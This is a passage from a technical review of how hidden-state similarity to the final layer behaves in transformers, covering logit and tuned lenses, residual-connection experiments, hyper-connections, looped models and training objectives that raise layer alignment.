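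Much of what the cosine measures may also have little to do with the next word. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the angle between the unembedding vector of the predicted token and the main directions along which hidden states differ from prompt to prompt in ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Averaged over all layers, the angle was 84° for questions with one-token answers and 87° for open-ended prompts. At the last layer it was still 73° and 82°. A centred cosine mostly reflects these main directions, so it can change a lot while the predicted token's score hardly changes. Guda thinks the near-orthogonality serves to protect the prediction from interference, but unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions would be nearly orthogonal anyway.

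### The logit lens

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if a middle layer l were its last. It applies the model's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax to a token's hidden state after layer l.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain what this leaves out. With W for the unembedding and LN for the final normalisation, the two sets of scores in a pre-norm model are:

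- final scores = W × LN(h(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(L))
- logit lens scores = W × LN(h(l))

The lens therefore shows what the model would predict if all the later layers added nothing.

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that logit lens predictions converged roughly monotonically to the final prediction. This is close to the claim that cosine similarity rises monotonically, but it concerns predictions rather than the directions of embeddings. The pattern did not hold up well in other models. Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, the top candidate in more than half the layers was often the input token.

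The logit lens is also biased toward some vocabulary items. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a dataset and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure, in bits, how much they differed from the final layer's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of the smallest Pythia model they used differed by only 0.0068 bits from those of a model 75 times its size. Part of the logit lens's convergence toward the final prediction can therefore come from this bias shrinking with depth, rather than from changes in the model's underlying prediction.

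### Learned lenses and the drifting basis

Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two causes and corrected for both. The first is that the updates of the later layers are not zero on average, and the model may come to depend on that average as a constant. They therefore add a learned vector b(l) to the hidden state. The second is that layers may represent the same information along different directions, so they also multiply the state by a learned matrix A(l). Together these make the tuned lens:

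tuned lens scores = W × LN(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

Each layer has its own A(l) and b(l), and the model's weights stay fixed during training. Training starts from the logit lens, with A(l) as the identity matrix, and minimises the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output rather than the true next word, the lens is not trained to extract information that the model does not use.

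The tuned lens had far less bias and gave better predictions than the logit lens in every model tested. Its predictions also tended to converge smoothly, with perplexity falling from layer to layer. To check whether the lens relies on information the model uses, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that mattered most to the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, removed them one at a time from the hidden state, and ran the remaining layers. The directions that most affected the lens also tended to affect the model's output most, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

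They also measured the drift that makes A(l) necessary by comparing the covariance matrices of Pythia 12B's layers, which record how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the matrices became steadily less alike as the layers got further apart. In many models the last layer's matrix differed sharply from those before it. A lens trained on one layer worked almost as well on its neighbours, but did worse on layers whose covariance was less similar.

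More recently, Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, found the same drift in the directions of individual concepts. Henry took pairs of sentences in which only one expressed a concept, such as formality, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at each layer. The differences at the start and end of the stretch of layers in which the concept becomes distinct had an average cosine of 0.285, an angle of about 73°, across 17 concepts and 29 models. Estimation error explains little of this, since repeated estimates of the same direction had a cosine of about 0.97. Subtracting one average from the other removes any component that all sentences share, so a concept's direction can turn this far while the raw cosine between layers stays high.

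The success of a learned lens is weak evidence that a layer's hidden states are similar to the final layer's. If a model rotated every hidden state by 90° at its last layer, a learned lens could apply the same rotation and reproduce the model's predictions exactly from layer L−1, where the cosine similarity would be 0. When a learned lens works at a layer where the logit lens fails, the information is present but not yet in the directions the unembedding uses, so a later layer has to move it there.

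### Three phases in recent models

Lombardo and colleagues trained lenses on 226 million tokens of text for the eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models in their study and compared them with the logit lens. In the two models with 32 billion parameters, the trained lens ranked the final token first, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000, at about 20% of positions from layer 1. Elsewhere they report 28% to 33% for the first layer. The logit lens could barely predict the final token until the last phase.

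They divide each network into three phases, with these average results:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the layers | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| Learned lens ranks the final token first | rises from about 20% to 35% | rises to about 56% | rises further |
| Logit lens ranks the final token first | about 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

One interpretation is that the first of three phases adds a set of candidate words to the hidden state, the second gradually strengthens one of them, and the third represents that word in the direction the unembedding uses to predict it.

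The phase boundaries come from the lenses' matrices, not their accuracy. For each layer, Lombardo and colleagues found the hidden-state directions that the lens corrects most and measured how much these overlap with the next layer's. The overlap rises, stays high for most of the network and falls near the end, and they placed the boundaries at the two bends in this curve. They searched for one bend in each half of the network, so they would have found three phases in almost any model. The shape of the curve is better evidence for the phases, since simple functions with a single peak fit it closely in all eight models.

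First-layer accuracy is also easy to overrate. At layer 1, a hidden state still contains a lot of information about the current word, and a learned matrix can associate that word with the words that usually follow it. Some of the 20% may therefore come from common word pairs the lens has learned, such as "United States", rather than from a prediction the model has begun to form. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

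The learned lens's accuracy rose with depth in all eight models, so on average the layers improve the prediction. But during the middle phase, which covers almost 60% of the network, applying the unembedding directly showed almost none of this improvement. The unembedding can read the state only in the last fifth of the network, which fits with the final-layer jump. Prediction and direction can therefore change at quite different depths, and layers may still be improving the prediction where the cosine curve is flat.

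The second phase also grew in proportion to the number of layers, while the other two stayed about the same length. If this continues in larger models, the logit lens will be uninformative for a larger share of the depth.

### Saturation events

A saturation event occurs when a token's top prediction stops changing with depth. Following a 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues define the saturation layer as the first layer whose top prediction under the logit lens matches that of every later layer. Every token has a saturation layer, at the latest the final layer, so only early saturation is informative.

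Belrose and colleagues define nearly the same quantity, which they call prediction depth, and measure it with both lenses. In Pythia 12B, predictions tended to settle at later layers for examples that took longer to learn in training. With the tuned lens, this correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, but with the logit lens it was negative on two of them. The layer at which a prediction appears to settle therefore depends on the lens as well as the model.

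Jiang and colleagues found that their image classifier, DeiT-S, had more early saturation events on the dataset where its hidden states were more similar to the final layer. They also found saturation events in Llama 3. But high similarity did not mean that the predictions had settled. On CIFAR-10, where similarity levelled off in the later layers, accuracy on the training images kept rising until the last layer. On ImageNet, most images went through to the last layer when each was allowed to stop at the first layer whose prediction passed a confidence threshold.

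### Does rising similarity imply a better prediction?

Theorem 2.2 in the same paper states that if a sample's similarity to the final layer rises from one layer to the next, the logit lens gives the correct class a higher probability too. It assumes neural collapse, a pattern that researchers have observed in classifiers at the end of training. Neural collapse has three parts:

- The final states of all inputs in a class become nearly identical.
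- The average final states of different classes move as far apart as possible.
- Each class's unembedding vector points in the same direction as that class's average final state.

The proof has four steps, for a sample whose correct class is k:

1. Under neural collapse, the final state points along the unembedding vector w(k), so a rising similarity to the final state is also a rising similarity to w(k).
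2. Jiang and colleagues assume that the states at the two layers have the same length. The score of class k, which is the dot product of the state with w(k), therefore rises by some amount δ.
3. With K classes and unembedding vectors of length 1, the most widely separated arrangement gives any two of these vectors a dot product of −1/(K − 1). The score of every other class therefore falls by δ/(K − 1).
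4. Since the score of class k rises and all the others fall, its probability rises.

The arrangement in step 3 is impossible when there are many more classes than dimensions, because a d-dimensional space can contain at most d + 1 vectors whose pairwise dot products are all negative. Llama-2-7B (4,096 dimensions, 32,000 vocabulary tokens), GPT-2 (768 dimensions, 50,257 tokens) and DeiT-S on ImageNet (384 dimensions, 1,000 classes) all exceed this limit. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes, which is well within it.

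This problem can be fixed, because the argument still holds if the other scores rise by less than δ. If the update is δ × w(k) plus something that affects no score, the score of another class i rises by δ × (w(i) · w(k)), which is always less than δ when w(i) and w(k) are different vectors of length 1. Requiring the states to have equal lengths is not a serious obstacle either, as long as the scores and the similarity are both computed from states after the final normalisation. Llama models, for example, scale every state to about the same length before the unembedding.

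The more serious gap is in the form of the update. Step 3 takes for granted that the update consists of a multiple of w(k) and a part orthogonal to every unembedding vector. Nothing in the theorem's assumptions guarantees this, and without it the conclusion can fail. Take three classes with the unembedding vectors (1, 0, 0), (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0), which is the widest possible arrangement, and a sample from class 1 with these states:

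| State | Length | Similarity to the final state | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| (5, 12, 0) | 13 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| (13, 0, 0) | 13 | 1 | 1.00 |

The lengths are equal, the final state points along the vector of class 1, and the similarity rises at each step. Yet the top prediction changes from class 1 to class 2 and back, because the first update moves the state much further towards class 2 than towards class 1. Rising similarity therefore does not imply saturation, even in a small classifier that satisfies all the stated assumptions.

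Neural collapse also describes text generators poorly, where each possible next token is a class. The same word can follow very different passages, and after each one the final state must also give suitable probabilities to the alternatives. Two states that both favour "the" should differ if one gives "a" a probability of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.01. The final state therefore need not point along the predicted word's vector, so step 1 fails too.

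### Predictions that take a detour

Predictions sometimes move away from the final answer, or reach the right answer and then lose it. Belrose and colleagues gave three models (BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo) prompts containing worked examples with incorrect answers. The tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and fell to chance by the last layer. Similarity to the final layer need not have fallen too, because the states may have been approaching a final state that gives the wrong answer.

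In the best-known example, intermediate predictions pass through English before reaching another language. For *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 models prompts with one obvious next word in a language other than English. One prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and left the last translation blank. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could use the logit lens to track each version's probability across layers.

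In the translation and fill-in-the-blank tasks, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the network. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it and rose sharply over the last five layers. The same sequence appeared in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to reproduce the final prediction would remove the intermediate preference for English that they wanted to observe. Any lens trained this way has the same drawback as a test of refinement.

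They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They do not conclude that the model first generates an English sentence and then translates it.

Similarity to the final layer could rise or fall during such a detour. Wendler and colleagues' curves track probabilities, so they don't show which happens, but a simple example shows that both are possible. Let the three coordinates of a hidden state represent the English word, the Chinese word and everything else, and let the final state be (0, 6, 5). An early state of (0, 0, 5) has a similarity of 0.64 to the final state. A middle state of (2, 1, 5) raises the similarity to 0.72, even though the logit lens favours the English word. A middle state of (6, 1, 5) lowers it to 0.50. The detour lowers the similarity only if the English component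 makes up a large part of the state. Guda's angles suggest that the components that decide the next word are usually small, so any fall is probably small too.

Later studies found that the detour through English depends on the model. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Schut, Gal and Farquhar as confirming that Llama-2 works through English. It then uses the logit lens to identify the language of the words that each layer predicts. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55 whatever the language of the prompt. BLOOM-7.1B showed no English bias. Its middle layers gave less probability to the prompt's language than its early and late layers did, but the probability of English stayed below 0.1.

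Tamo and colleagues also compared hidden states for the same question in English and another language, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. Their results put an indirect limit on how similar the middle layers can be to the final layer. In BLOOM, the cosine between the English and Arabic versions was at least 0.97 in the middle layers, an angle of no more than 14°, and fell to 0.36 in the late layers, an angle of 69°. For the two versions to move that far apart, at least one of them must have turned by 27° or more after the middle layers. If the fall to 0.36 reaches the last layer, the cosine between that version's middle-layer and final-layer states was at most 0.89. The limit is approximate because the published cosines are averages over many prompts, and part of the turn could come from the final normalisation. These results also don't show whether similarity to the final layer fell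 at any layer.

An experiment in the same study supports the idea that the last layers determine the output language. Qwen-3-32B originally answered in the right language only 8% of the time when the instructions were in English and the questions in another language. Tamo and colleagues retrained only its last two layers, and the figure rose to nearly 100%. Retraining randomly chosen layers instead ruined its accuracy. Retraining the last two layers changed the final hidden states for a given prompt but left those of the middle layers the same. A middle layer's similarity to the final layer can therefore change even when the middle layer's computation does not.

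High cosine similarity between languages is weak evidence of shared meaning. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, found cosines close to 0.9 between English and each of seven other languages in the middle layers of Gemma3 4B and Qwen3 8B. One of the seven was Jinghpaw, which the models can barely translate. On a standard translation score where higher is better, Gemma3 got 1.2 for Jinghpaw and 35.4 for German. Much of the 0.9 must come from something other than understanding, such as a component that most hidden states share.

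### Middle layers on other tasks

In some vision transformers, an earlier layer gives more useful hidden states than the last one. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They compared every layer of several models, including transformers and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. They used 32 text-embedding tasks, which use a text's hidden states as a summary of the text, for example to classify it or find similar ones.

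*Layer by Layer* reports that some intermediate layer did better than the last one in nearly every task. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues think middle layers have already discarded low-level noise but still keep information that later layers compress away. Choosing the best of many layers makes some improvement likely by chance, but chance would not explain improvements as large as 16% or why the best layers cluster near the middle.

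Other research shows a similar decline at the end. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of comparisons between language models and brain recordings, describes a study of models trained on one language. The correlations between their embeddings increased through the late-intermediate layers and dropped at the last one. In multilingual models, correlations between languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the network and then declined. The review also describes a test of four models that read one text and write another, in which the match with brain activity never peaked at the final layer.

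A rising cosine is compatible with all of this, because embedding tasks compare texts within a layer and do not depend on how close a text's state is to its own final state. Suppose that the first coordinate of a hidden state records a text's topic, the second records the next word, and the state passes through (1, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Its cosine similarity to the final state rises at every layer, from 0.32 to 0.60, 0.89 and 1. The topic signal peaks at the second layer and then shrinks, both in absolute size and as a share of the state. A classifier that sorts texts by topic would therefore probably do better with the second layer than with the last, even though the cosine keeps rising.

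## Experiments that change the residual connections

All the transformers measured so far have residual connections, so those measurements cannot separate the effect of the connections from the effect of training. Some researchers have trained networks without the connections. Others have skipped or rearranged the layers of trained models, or replaced the running sum with another way of combining layers. Few of these studies report similarity to the final layer, so most of the evidence concerns similarity between layers in general.

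### Training with and without residual connections

Jiang and colleagues trained two nine-layer networks on the MNIST digits, one with residual connections and one without. Both were multilayer perceptrons, which have feed-forward layers but no attention. For each layer, they computed its cosine similarity and CKA with the last layer, and the accuracy of the final classifier applied directly to that layer.

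CKA rose in line with accuracy in models with residual connections, but in models without them it could be high at layers where the classifier did badly. Cosine similarity still agreed with accuracy in those models. Jiang and colleagues explain the mismatch between CKA and accuracy by rotation. CKA is unaffected by rotation, but a classifier trained on final-layer vectors fails on a layer whose vectors are rotated relative to them. They conclude that residual connections eliminate such rotations.

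This effect is expected because the order of a layer's coordinates is arbitrary in a network without residual connections. Shuffling the coordinates at layer 4 and rearranging the weights on either side to match would leave every prediction and CKA value the same, but it would change the cosine between layers 4 and 9. Training starts from random weights and doesn't favor any order, so a coordinate at one layer has no particular relation to the same coordinate at the next. A residual connection adds each coordinate of a layer's input to the same coordinate of its output, so shuffling one layer alone would add mismatched coordinates. All the layers would have to be shuffled the same way, which leaves every cosine unchanged.

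"Eliminate" is too strong, though, because a residual layer can still turn a state if its update is long enough. Turning a state by an angle θ without changing its length takes an update 2 sin(θ/2) times as long as the state, which is 0.17 for 10° and 1.41 for 90°. Large rotations in a single layer therefore need long updates, but small rotations can add up across layers, as the drifting concept directions that Henry measured suggest. The experiment is also small, with an easy dataset and no attention.

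Jiang and colleagues also compared the length of the state carried by the residual connection with the length of the layer's update, in DeiT-S on ImageNet images. They plot the ratios of state length to update length and describe them as high. This is nearly equivalent to the high similarity between adjacent layers in that model, because if the state is k times as long as an orthogonal update, the cosine between the layer's input and output is k/√(k² + 1), which is 0.89 for k = 2 and 0.98 for k = 5. Despite the high ratios, widely separated layers of the same model were almost orthogonal.

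### Removing the connections from one block

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, trained several vision transformers, each with the skip (residual) connections removed from one block. They then measured the CKA similarity between every pair of layers. The layers before the altered block resembled one another, as did the layers after it, but the two groups had very little similarity to each other. In an ordinary vision transformer, early and late layers are much more alike. Removing the connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4%.

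CKA is unaffected by rotation, so rotation cannot explain this result. The residual connection must also carry content, so that inputs with similar states early on still have similar states later. Much of the similarity between early and late layers in an ordinary vision transformer therefore comes from this carried content, and a network can lose that similarity and keep most of its performance. CKA similarity to the last layer would stay low up to the altered block and then jump, which could still be a monotone rise.

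How much a skip connection carries also depends on the token and the depth. In ViT-B/16, Raghu and colleagues found that the class token passed through the first half of the network mainly by skip connections, while the patch tokens received large updates. The pattern reversed in the second half. This fits the late change in the class token's direction that Jacobs and colleagues later found in DINOv2.

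Later studies have mostly examined intact networks. *Teaching Matters* (2022) uses CKA to compare what the skip connection carries with the output of each attention layer. In CLIP and in a model trained on labelled images, the two were similar in early layers and very different after a certain depth. In a model trained to reconstruct masked images, they were similar at several depths, so the training objective matters as well as the architecture. *Exploring Transformer Placement in Variational Autoencoders for Tabular Data Generation* (2026) measures CKA between a block's input and the state at each step inside the block, in a small transformer. Similarity dropped after normalisation and attention, then rose significantly once the residual connection added the input back. Nobody seems to have repeated the removal experiment in a large language model or measured cosine similarity to the final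 layer in a network altered this way.

*All are Worth Words* (2022) tests long skip connections from early blocks to late ones in an image-generating transformer. Neighbouring blocks had similar states both without these connections and when the network added the early state to the late one. Their similarity was low when the network concatenated the two states and used a learned matrix to project the result back to the original size. This matrix replaces the state instead of adding to it, so how a network combines two states affects this similarity more than whether a long connection exists.

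### Skipping, repeating and reordering layers

If layers share a basis, a layer should be able to work with a state from a different depth. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformer Layers as Painters* by changing the path through trained models, mainly Llama-2-7B, whose weights they kept frozen, and BERT-Large.

Llama-2-7B coped fairly well when they skipped a middle layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, but skipping an early layer was catastrophic. They then altered whole runs of middle layers. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

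1. replacing every layer in the run with a copy of the centre layer
2. skipping the run
3. giving all the layers in the run the same input and averaging their outputs
4. running the layers in reverse order
5. running them in random order, or repeating the averaged version several times

Layers run in the wrong order are thus still more useful than no layers. Performance fell most on mathematical and reasoning tasks, where a later step may need the result of an earlier one.

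Repeating a layer may be so harmful because its updates point in the same direction. Suppose each update is a fifth as long as the initial state and orthogonal to it. Five identical updates rotate the state by 45°, but five mutually orthogonal ones rotate it by only 24°. Sun, Pickett and colleagues similarly found that in Llama-2-7B, skipping five middle layers preserved the usual pattern of cosine similarities, but repeating the centre layer made the states drift apart.

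Their cosine maps of the unaltered models show three groups of layers. In Llama-2-13B, the first few layers differ from a large middle group, and the last one or two differ from both. The paper's earlier version, *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), includes maps for Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the last group is a single layer at every size. Similarity to the final layer should therefore be fairly flat through the middle layers and jump at the end, as the displacement measurements of Shibata and colleagues also suggest.

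These experiments are good evidence that middle layers share a basis. They are better evidence than the maps alone, because a few shared outlier coordinates can raise a cosine without making a layer work on an unfamiliar input. They do not show that residual connections are the cause, since every model had them. Sun, Pickett and colleagues hypothesize that they are, and suggest repeating the tests on models without them.

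### Changing how the layers' outputs combine

A standard residual connection gives the old state and the new update fixed weights, both 1 in a pre-norm model. In a post-norm model, the normalisation after each block shrinks both weights. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, derive the factor as 1/√(σ(h)² + σ(u)² + 2σ(h,u)), where σ(h) and σ(u) are the standard deviations of the state and the update, and σ(h,u) is their covariance. If every update is uncorrelated with the state and half as large, the factor is 0.89, so 7% of the starting vector is left after 24 blocks.

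Hyper-connections replace the fixed weights with learned ones. The network keeps n copies of the state, h₁ to hₙ, and each block f does the following:

- input to the block: x = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ
- new copy j: bⱼ f(x) + r₁ⱼh₁ + … + rₙⱼhₙ

The final state is the sum of the copies. With one copy and all weights equal to 1, this is an ordinary pre-norm connection.

Zhu and colleagues trained the language model OLMo-1B with and without hyper-connections. The hyper-connected version had much lower cosine similarity between adjacent layers, and the similarity varied more between states. With four copies of the hidden state, its perplexity on one validation set was 17.5, against 18.0 for the standard model, so good predictions don't require high similarity between adjacent layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* attributes this high similarity to the residual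 architecture. The comparison supports that explanation because only the connections changed. Zhu and colleagues did not report cosine similarity to the final layer, or any cosine similarity for a post-norm model.

They traced how much each layer contributes to later ones and found that the starting word vector fed into most layers but not into the final output. A standard model can remove that vector only by learning an update that cancels it. They argue that keeping it usually harms next-word prediction, especially when the model uses the same matrix for its starting vectors and its unembedding, as OLMo-1B does. This supports the idea that a text-generating model has to move its representation away from the current word.

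Hyper-connected models also often stored a contribution with a positive sign in one copy and a negative sign in another, so it cancelled in the final sum. The similarity curve then depends on which vector counts as the hidden state. If two copies are (5, 1) and (−5, 1) and the final direction is (0, 1), each copy has a similarity of 0.20 but their sum has a similarity of 1. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses CKA to compare the copies within each layer of a 781-million-parameter model of this kind, but this comparison does not measure how a state changes with depth.

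Attention residuals, a 2026 design by the Kimi Team, drop the running sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the input to layer l as a weighted average of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights set by a softmax that uses a learned vector for each layer. A layer can give an earlier output almost no weight without cancelling it, and a later layer can give it more weight again. If three successive layers put nearly all their weight on output A, then on an orthogonal output B, then on A again, the cosine similarities of their inputs to the third layer's input are about 1, 0 and 1.

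*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large language model that already uses the design at scale, in a version that groups every four transformer blocks and lets later layers select among the groups' sums. But nobody seems to have published a curve of each layer's similarity to the final layer for a model with attention residuals.

The closest evidence comes from Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), who argue in *Delta Attention Residuals* that neighbouring running sums become too alike in deep layers for attention to choose between them. In a 28-layer model, the largest attention weight fell to about 0.2 when layers attended to running sums, but stayed near 0.6 when they attended to the separate changes that layers made. Luo et al. call the running-sum weights near-uniform, although equal weights over 28 sources would be only about 0.04 each. They did not measure how similar the sums were,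 and they tested their own reimplementation of the running-sum version, which differs from the design described in *Depth Memory*.

### Layers that run in a loop

A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times. In *Hyperloop Transformers*, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) measured the cosine similarity between all pairs of layers in standard, looped and hyper-connected models, using 50 million tokens. In the looped models, a layer's state in one pass resembled its state in the other passes, with an average cosine of 0.74 in the smallest model and 0.92 in the largest. Adding hyper-connections between passes lowered the larger models' values to 0.87 and improved perplexity at every size. Zeitoun and colleagues also applied the unembedding to each layer and found that the predictions of both kinds of looped model were best aligned with the vocabulary at the end of a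 pass, which suggests that the alignment weakens when the next pass begins.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models each layer converges to its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle on every pass. Similarity to the final layer then repeats too, and unless it is constant, it must fall at some point in each cycle. If four looped layers have similarities of 0.87, 0.94, 0.98 and 1, for example, the similarity drops from 1 to 0.87 when the next pass begins. A researcher who recorded only the end of each pass would miss this drop and see the similarity level off.

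Residual connections inside the loop do not prevent the state from repeating. If a pass only adds updates to the state and the state ends where it began, the updates sum to zero, so the layers undo one another's changes. Some looped models also read the input again on every pass, and *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) groups the eight models it follows by this difference. Re-reading adds another term to the sum, but a repeating cycle still produces a repeating similarity curve. This is the clearest case against a monotonic rise, although it rests on the reported cycles, not on a published similarity curve.

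### A common basis without a guaranteed rise

The comparisons with and without residual connections show that the connections give layers a common basis, and the OLMo comparison shows that the standard kind raises adjacent-layer similarity, but neighbouring layers can still differ sharply. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports CKA between the residual-stream states of a pretrained language model that generates text by filling in masked words. It was 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and close to 1 between neighbours after that. A few very large values written at layer 6 could explain the drop, since CKA is sensitive to outliers.

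A common basis does not guarantee that similarity to the final layer rises monotonically. If three layers add (2, 2), (0, 3) and then (3, 0), the similarity dips from 1 to 0.92, then returns to 1. If the first two updates are swapped, it rises from 0.71 to 0.92 to 1. The basis, the updates and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether the similarity falls depends on the order in which the trained layers write their updates. Residual connections do not fix that order.

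## Experiments that change the training objective

Residual connections don't fix the order of the updates, so the order depends on training. The standard loss depends only on the final states, but several groups have added terms that depend on the intermediate states. If such a term greatly increases similarity to the final layer without making the predictions worse, standard training was not maximising that similarity.

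### A loss at every layer

Jiang and colleagues propose aligned training, which applies the final classifier W to the hidden state at every layer. Each layer then has its own cross-entropy loss (CE), which is small when the layer gives the right answer a high probability. Training minimises a weighted sum of these losses:

total loss = λ(1) × CE(W h(1)) + … + λ(L) × CE(W h(L)), where λ(l) = 2l/(L(L + 1))

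The weights add up to 1 and grow in proportion to depth. In a 12-layer model, layer 1 has a weight of 0.013 and layer 12 has 0.154. Deeper layers get larger weights because early layers have processed the input less, so their losses are larger and would otherwise dominate the sum. When Jiang and colleagues gave every layer the same weight on ImageNet, the early layers predicted better and the final layer predicted worse.

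Even with the increasing weights, the final layer contributes only 15% of the sum. Earlier work had found that training on a summed loss alone harms the final layer, so Jiang and colleagues use the ordinary loss on odd-numbered steps and the summed loss on even-numbered ones. Averaged over two steps, the final layer's weight is 0.58.

Neural collapse explains why this should raise the cosine. If the final state points roughly along the correct class's vector in W, and the summed loss pulls an intermediate state towards the same vector, the angle between the two states must be small. If they are 10° and 20° from the class vector, for example, the angle between them is at most 30° and their cosine is at least 0.87. But the loss depends only on the classifier's output, and a classifier with ten classes uses at most ten of the 384 dimensions in DeiT-S, so an intermediate state could have a component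 in the other dimensions that the final state lacks.

Aligned training substantially raised the average similarity to the final layer in DeiT-S on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues also trained a version with a separate classifier for each layer. The two versions had about the same accuracy at each layer, but the one with the shared classifier had higher similarity to the final layer. This similarity therefore depends on whether a layer represents the classes with the same directions as the final layer, as well as on how well it predicts.

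Jiang and colleagues measure how many layers a task needs by its effective depth, the first layer at which the final classifier's accuracy reaches 1 − ε, for a chosen small ε. This is unrelated to Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein's measure of the same name. On the CIFAR-10 training images, effective depth was 12 for a standard 12-layer model and about 7 for an aligned one. Standard models with 6, 9 and 12 layers all kept improving up to the last layer, so standard training seems to spread the computation over however many layers there are. Cutting the aligned model to 6 or 9 layers gave slightly higher accuracy than training a standard model with that many layers.

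On ImageNet, which needs more layers, the early-stopping test with a confidence threshold gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.28% | none |
| Aligned, one shared classifier | 77.96% | 1.36-fold |
| A separate classifier at each layer | 78.32% | 1.42-fold |

A 1.36-fold speed-up, counted in layers, means the model runs about 8.8 of its 12 layers per image. The aligned model lost 2.3 points of accuracy, but some of that loss probably comes from stopping early rather than from the training.

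Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained language models this way. BERT became more accurate at every layer on text classification tasks. After GPT-2 was trained further on Wikipedia text, its intermediate layers were more similar to the final layer and had lower perplexity, and more of its predictions stopped changing at an early layer.

These curves show that similarity can be much higher than it is under standard training. Like the earlier curves, they are averages, so they don't show whether similarity rises at every layer for each input.

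### Adding the cosine to the loss

A more direct way to raise the similarity is to reward it. Jiang and colleagues tried adding this penalty to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a coefficient β:

penalty = λ(1) × (1 − cos(h(1), h(L))) + … + λ(L) × (1 − cos(h(L), h(L)))

The last term is always zero. In a 12-layer DeiT model on ImageNet, the penalty improved similarity and layer-by-layer accuracy only slightly, far less than aligned training did.

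Jiang and colleagues suspect an imbalance between the two objectives. The cosine term makes the layers agree but doesn't make their states useful for telling classes apart, whereas the cross-entropy loss at each layer does both. This explanation is a guess, and a larger β might have given a different result.

Another possible explanation is that the penalty's formula uses raw hidden states, while the similarity curves use centred ones. If the penalty was computed on raw states, the network could have satisfied it by adding the same large vector to every state. Centring would remove that vector, so the measured similarity would barely change.

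*SimReg* (2026) also found little benefit from constraining the middle layers. It adds a loss based on embedding similarity during language model pretraining. In a model with a billion parameters, applying this loss to the intermediate layers improved performance only negligibly, and applying it to the last layer alone was enough. The paper attributes this to middle-layer states blending information from many earlier tokens, which only the last layers turn into the distinct meanings needed to predict the next word. The experiment measured prediction loss, not similarity to the final layer, so it bears only on whether constraining the middle layers is useful.

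### Penalising the final-layer jump

Shibata and colleagues had more success with a cosine penalty. Theirs applies to neighbouring layers and was designed to remove the final-layer jump, which grows during standard training. It is a weighted sum of the displacements Ψ(l), which measure how far each layer turns a state:

penalty = w(1) × Ψ(1) + … + w(L) × Ψ(L), where w(l) = e^(αl)/(e^α + e^(2α) + … + e^(αL))

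They add this to the ordinary loss with a coefficient of 1. The weights w(l) sum to 1, and α controls how strongly they favour the last layers. With α = 0, all layers count equally, while with α = 1, the last three layers have weights of 0.09, 0.23 and 0.63, in order of depth.

The penalty applies to every layer because penalising only the last one moved the jump to the second-last. A high α had a similar but milder effect. With α = 3, the displacement at layer 10 of the 12-layer model was 0.087, compared with 0.056 in the standard model.

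Shibata and colleagues trained Llama-style models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The table compares standard training with α = 1. The task score is the average over nine tests, mostly of reading, reasoning and science questions. The similarity can be calculated directly from the last displacement.

| | 170 million parameters | 1 billion | 3.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 16 | 30 |
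| Jump rate at the last layer, standard | 7.24 | 5.42 | 5.21 |
| Jump rate at the last layer, with penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average task score, standard | 47.5 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| Average task score, with penalty | 48.5 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
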